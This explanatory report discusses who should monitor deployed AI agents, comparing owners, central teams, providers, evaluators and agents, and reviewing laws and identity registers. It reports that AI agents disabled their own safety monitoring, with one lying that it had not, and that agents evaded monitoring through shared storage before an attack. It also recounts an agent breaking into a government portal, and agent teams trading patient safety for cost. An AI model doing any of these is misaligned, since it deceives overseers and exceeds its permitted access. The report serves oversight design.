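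A watcher has to be able to see the problem and should be able to stop the agent. The watcher should also have something to lose if the agent fails, because warnings are otherwise easy to ignore, and should be independent of the agent's work, because someone with a deadline may explain a warning away. None of the six candidates has all four qualities.

| Candidate | What it can see | Can it stop the agent? | Does it bear the cost of failure? | Is it independent of the agent's work? |
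|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The machine, the results and the purpose of the work | Yes | Most of it | No |
| Central platform or SRE team | Machines and spending across many agents, but little about each one's purpose | Yes, if the company gives it that authority | Some, because it handles the incidents | Mostly |
| Harness maker | Its own code and users' bug reports | Usually only if it hosts the agent | Little beyond its reputation | Yes, but not of faults in the harness |
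| Model provider | The text that the agent sends to and receives from the model | It can refuse calls to the model | Little, unless many customers have the problem | Yes, but not of faults in the model |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company shows it, usually afterwards | Rarely | Little | Mostly, though it depends on the company for access |
| The agent | Its context and what its tools return | It can end a task, unless it has crashed | No | No |

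These are judgments about typical arrangements, and some of the powers are weaker than they look. Even if the model provider had refused all of Ash's calls, Ash's two endless shell scripts would have kept running, because they didn't use the model.

### Owners and central teams

In a 2006 interview, Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, summed up one way of running software as "you build it, you run it". The developers who write a service also answer its alarms, at night if necessary. They know the service well enough to fix the cause of a problem, and they have a reason to fix it because the alarms interrupt their sleep.

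An agent's owner has the same advantage. Often only the owner knows that a daily report goes to someone who has left, or that a supplier's address in the memory store is out of date. But one person or a small team can't easily cover nights and weekends. If an owner checks an agent at 9 a.m. every weekday and failures are equally likely at any hour, a failure will go unnoticed for about 22 hours on average, and for almost 72 hours if it happens just after Friday's check.

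Owners also change jobs and forget what they started. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners who govern AI in large organizations worry about agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to shut them down.

Google popularized the main alternative, a central team of site reliability engineers who run services for many groups of developers. Before taking on a service, these engineers hold a readiness review, in which they check its alarms, capacity, backups and emergency procedures. The engineers and developers also agree on a reliability target. The failures that the target allows are called the error budget:

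B = (1 − s) × N

Here, s is the target share of successful runs and N is the number of runs in a period. An hourly job runs 720 times in 30 days, so a target of 99% allows about seven failures. If the service uses up its budget, the developers stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service recovers.

A central team can employ specialists and provide round-the-clock cover. It can also compare many machines, as Microsoft did with RESIN. But it knows less about what each service is for, and developers who don't answer alarms may care less about causing them. Google reduces the second problem by letting its reliability engineers hand a troublesome service back to its developers.

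Both practices come from ordinary services and would need changes for agents. A readiness review checks an agent as it is on one day, but an OpenClaw agent can later rewrite its instructions and add scheduled jobs. The central team should therefore repeat the review whenever the agent's model or tools change, and otherwise every few months.

An error budget can miss latent failures. A disk that takes 100 days to fill uses none of the budget until something fails, and an email with the wrong name in it counts as a success unless somebody complains. A central team could add a second condition, such as having at least 30 days left before the agent reaches any known limit, and stop the owner from giving the agent new work if it fails that condition or exhausts its error budget.

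### Harness makers and model providers

Harness makers can repair faults that many agents share. When OpenClaw's developers fixed the growing session list, they fixed it for everyone who installed the new version. But harness makers normally can't see how full a user's disk is, and they can't stop an agent on the user's machine. They influence agents mainly through default settings, such as how long the harness keeps transcripts.

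Model providers see more of what an agent does. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews agents' reasoning and actions when they do something consequential, such as deleting data or handling sensitive information. Depending on how the owner's software calls the model, OpenAI may be able to stop the conversation or only to send an alert, and the monitor doesn't cover some types of request. It runs while the agent works, so an action may be complete by the time the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.

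The owner still has to deal with whatever the provider finds. OpenAI tells developers to halt further actions, keep the records and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. If a false alarm interrupts a nightly backup and the owner's software doesn't handle the error, the backup stops without alerting the owner.

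The monitor checks for misread instructions but not for growing resource use, so an agent that correctly saves every report its owner asked for could fill the disk without being flagged.

Providers can restrict a model everywhere at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests, adding monitoring of whole runs, and giving users more visibility and control.

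In that case OpenAI was both provider and owner, so it could see how people were using the model. With outside customers, a provider may depend on complaints, as Anthropic did when users were the first to notice Claude Code's reasoning bug. A provider's financial interests can also differ from the owner's, since a provider that charges by the token earns more from an agent stuck in a loop, at least until the customer notices.

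### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are the most independent candidates, but they need permission to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI invited them, chose the period they would investigate and could redact non-public information, although METR could say whether the report left any important redactions undescribed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

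The evaluators received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They also worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They acknowledged that this concern affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR found that before the attack, agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated for days through shared storage that apparently nobody was watching. Shared storage therefore needs its own owner, because each agent's owner may assume somebody else is checking it.

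The evaluators arrived at OpenAI about two weeks after the attack. Outsiders who arrive that late can investigate a serious failure or test whether a company's monitors work, but they aren't there to notice when a disk fills up.

### Agents that watch themselves

An agent can check its disk, scheduled jobs and logs more often than a person would, but it can't report that it has crashed, and it can be wrong about its own work, as Ash was about the deleted email. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, meaning they can carry out well-defined tasks by themselves. A level 3 agent would also recognize when a situation was beyond its competence and hand over to a person, which the agents in the study did not do reliably.

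An agent can also interfere with the monitor. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) relays an account OpenAI published in October, in which two agents working inside the company interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One suppressed alerts to the security team. The other removed a program's connection to the monitor, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behavior. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that workloads launched by agents could fall outside monitoring. It adds that OpenAI plans to require a safety case for each category of workload, meaning a reasoned argument that monitoring is adequate.

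An agent can run checks on itself, but somebody else should control the monitor and receive its alerts. That person also needs an alert that fires when the monitor stops reporting, in case an agent silences it.

### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

Adding a second agent to watch the first doesn't guarantee that either will check the whole system. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but acted less safely or ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

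In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. A program within the budget could treat at most 14 patients, and so catch at most half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

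An ordinary team had one manager that divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the gap did not consistently grow with the model's ability. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

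Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies for the gap. Reviews of each programmer's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

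The most reliable remedy was for the manager to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe. Naming a lead without writing the document was the next best choice for the sepsis task, but its effect varied between models.

To find out why, the team had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then used regression to estimate how much of each arrangement's advantage these three behaviors explained. The figures are in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across all five models.

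| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain that the three behaviors did not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Testing, discovery and repair explained most of the advantage of a single agent or a safety lead. They explained almost none of the document's effect, probably because the document made each programmer more cautious. An agent with a narrow assignment often never ran the complete program, and it was more likely to leave a problem alone if it saw one in another agent's part.

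This is direct evidence about agents, but it has limits. The regression can't prove that the behaviors caused the better results, and in the news task they explained the gap less clearly. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which risks hindsight bias, although it had to quote evidence for every judgment. All five models came from Anthropic. The tasks also deliberately set safety against cost in a short project, so they didn't test problems that accumulate slowly over months.

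### How far this applies to people

The idea of diffused responsibility comes from experiments on people. tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) recounts a well-known one by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which participants heard someone having a seizure. Of those who believed they were alone with the victim, 85% tried to help, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could also hear.

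The lower figure is the chance that one particular person helps. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help is

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%

Even if each person in a group feels less responsible, the group can be about as likely to act as one person alone, provided that everybody notices the emergency. A slowly filling disk is harder to notice than a seizure. The teams of agents often failed to notice the harm because no agent ran the test that would have revealed it.

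People and agents also keep to their own tasks for different reasons. Agents are trained to follow instructions closely, while an employee may stay silent for fear of annoying a manager. The agents in each team shared one model, so they probably tended to miss the same things. Human colleagues differ more in what they notice. A programmer agent can be made safety lead by changing its instructions, but a person given that role also needs time away from other work.

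The experiment therefore supports giving one person both the duty and the authority to check the whole system, though it can't show how much this would improve a human team's results. The arrangement also fits Turner's finding that before disasters, many parties each held a small part of the evidence.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The incident shows how long news of a problem can take to reach the people affected, although it was not a latent resource failure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament.

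OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs and had recorded the incident internally by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. On September 10, at least 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's security team saw it nearly 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach.

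OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay.

OpenAI supplied the model and ran the agent, so responsibility being split between companies can't explain why detection took weeks. About 90% of the 92 days passed before Services Australia received any message. Faster detection and a deadline for telling affected organizations could have saved weeks, while a better contact address could have saved only a few days.

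Government agencies can also be slow to report problems. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* covers an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. In 71% of cases, it reported the breach 50 days or more after learning of it. When an organization has a duty to report, a specific person should therefore be responsible for sending the notice by a set date.

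### What laws and guidance require

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the providers of an AI system and its deployers, the organizations that use it in their work. Most of the Act's monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of these systems must build in automatic logging, monitor performance after release and report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Deployers must monitor the system's operation, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell the provider about serious incidents. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, so owners need to check which dates and amendments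 now apply.

These duties cover few latent resource failures. Serious incidents under the Act involve harm such as death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so losing an agent's memory store would not usually qualify. Someone who runs a personal agent at home isn't a deployer. A deployer who deletes logs after six months can't use them to show when an eight-month-old fault began.

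*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the Act's human oversight rules because they rely on people being able to follow a system's behavior in real time and halt or reverse its actions. This objection is strong when the agent sends emails or makes payments, but weaker for the machine the agent runs on, because an owner can check disk usage and freeze a process.

The US guidance is voluntary. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a program of industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. It does not assign monitoring duties to owners or providers.

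In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published more specific advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends ten practices, which include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, validating the monitors, keeping evidence, and notifying affected parties and the government. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines an incident as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's rules or controls. A memory file that slowly goes out of date would not meet this definition, but regular validation of monitors could have exposed Equifax's expired certificate.

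Singapore's framework for agentic AI deals more directly with roles inside an organization. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), version 1.0 makes human accountability one of four pillars. It also adapts human approval of agents' actions to counter automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. For example, an owner who approves an agent's list of proposed deletions every week may eventually stop reading it.

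Regulators tend to hold the deployer responsible, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, but this is harder to apply when several companies' agents work on one task. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent. In August 2026 the Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues for agents that work across organizations. Who should monitor an agent for drift after deployment and who may suspend its approval are still research questions, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026).

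### Registers and identifiers

A company can't assign a watcher to an agent it doesn't know about, so it should keep a register of each agent's purpose, owner, deputy, machine, credentials, spending cap and end date. This supplements the register of jobs and processes on each machine, described earlier.

An identifier links an agent's entry in the register to its actions. If several agents share an employee's login, a log may show only that the employee deleted a file. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes exploring ways to distinguish agents from people, link an agent to the person for whom it acts, and record its actions under its own identity. It also considers an existing standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across systems. A company could revoke an agent's identity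 when its project ends, withdrawing its access to many services.

The NIST draft leaves open whether an agent's identity should persist or exist only for one task. Short-lived identities limit the damage from a stolen credential, but they can hide what accumulates across tasks. An agent with a new identity for each of its 48 daily turns would look like 48 agents that each did very little. A permanent identifier for the agent, with temporary credentials for each task, would avoid this problem.

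NIST's draft covers only agents inside organizations, not personal ones. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Registers also go out of date. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents with one owner each, and 15% of the owners leave every year. About 150 agents a year will then lose their owner. If the company checks the register every 90 days, each of these agents will go an average of 45 days without an owner, and about 18 agents will have no owner at any time. Linking the register to personnel records would reduce the delay.

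An entry could also expire unless its owner renews it. If the owner doesn't respond, the register should notify the deputy and then the central team before anyone suspends the agent, because it may be running the only backup.

### Privacy and the cost of central logging

A central log can reveal problems that no single owner would notice, but it may collect private emails, medical details and passwords from every agent in the company. An attacker would then need to break into only one place to get all of it. Employees may also object if their managers can read everything they ask an agent to do.

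Privacy settings can make problems harder to investigate. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring system may not include a reason, for example when OpenAI has agreed not to retain the customer's data. The owner then knows which request had a problem, but has to use its own records to find out what went wrong.

Reading the logs can cost far more than storing them. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 48 turns a day, with 100,000 characters of context per turn. The full text is 4.8 GB a day, or about 864 GB over six months, which is inexpensive to store. But another model would have to process about 1.2 billion tokens a day to read it all. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that costs $1,200 a day, or about $438,000 a year. Reading a random 1% sample would cost $12 a day but would miss most rare events.

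Large companies may consider the full cost worthwhile. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that has reviewed tens of millions of interactions with OpenAI's internal coding agents.

The central team can detect most latent resource failures without reading any text. It needs figures such as free disk space, memory use, spending and the time of each job's last success. For memory probes, the owner can keep the questions and answers and send only the number of correct answers. The owner can also keep the full transcripts, under a rule that lets investigators read them after a serious incident. This protects privacy fairly well, but the central team would still have to trust the owner to run the probes honestly.

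### A division of duties

Each agent should have one named person who is responsible for it as a whole, and the other parties should have narrower duties based on what they can see and control.

| Party | Duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Set the agent's purpose and end date, answer alarms, test its memory, approve permanent deletions and tell affected people about failures | Knows what the work is for |
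| Central team | Keep the register, run the gauges, absence alerts and quotas, and pause an agent when its owner does not respond | Sees many agents and has no stake in finishing their tasks |
| Harness maker | Set bounded defaults, record every job and process, and warn users about known faults | Can fix a fault for every user |
| Model provider | Enforce spending caps, monitor for misread instructions and give notice of model changes | Controls calls to the model |
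| Outside evaluator | Test the monitors periodically and investigate serious failures | Has the least interest in a good result |
| Agent | Check its own work and report problems, without control over its monitors or quotas | Can check more often than people |

The central team also needs a rule for when to step in. If a disk is forecast to fill in 14 days, the owner might have seven days to respond and the deputy three more. The central team would then have four days to free space or pause the agent. The team should be able to pause an agent without the owner's consent, but not delete the agent's files, since it may not know which ones matter.

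Somebody running an agent at home has no central team to watch it. A hosting company could supply the gauges, quotas and absence alerts, and a friend or relative could be the second person to receive the alerts. Most hosts aren't legally required to provide these tools for personal agents, so the owner would have to choose one that does.

This division relies on owners who may not have time to do their part. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* reports that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and its decisions. An owner who spent two minutes a day on each of 200 agents would need 6 hours and 40 minutes. The company could then have someone to blame for each agent while nobody was watching it, and would have little reason to look further because the register listed an owner for every agent.

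Automatic checks would reduce the work. If they flagged 3% of the 200 agents each day, the owner would have six to examine. But these checks work best for disks, memory and missed jobs, which a central team could handle without the owner. They are much worse at detecting the problems that need the owner, such as an outdated fact or a job that no longer has a purpose. A company could limit how many agents one person may own and launch more only when somebody has time for them, although it would give up some of the savings that led it to use agents.
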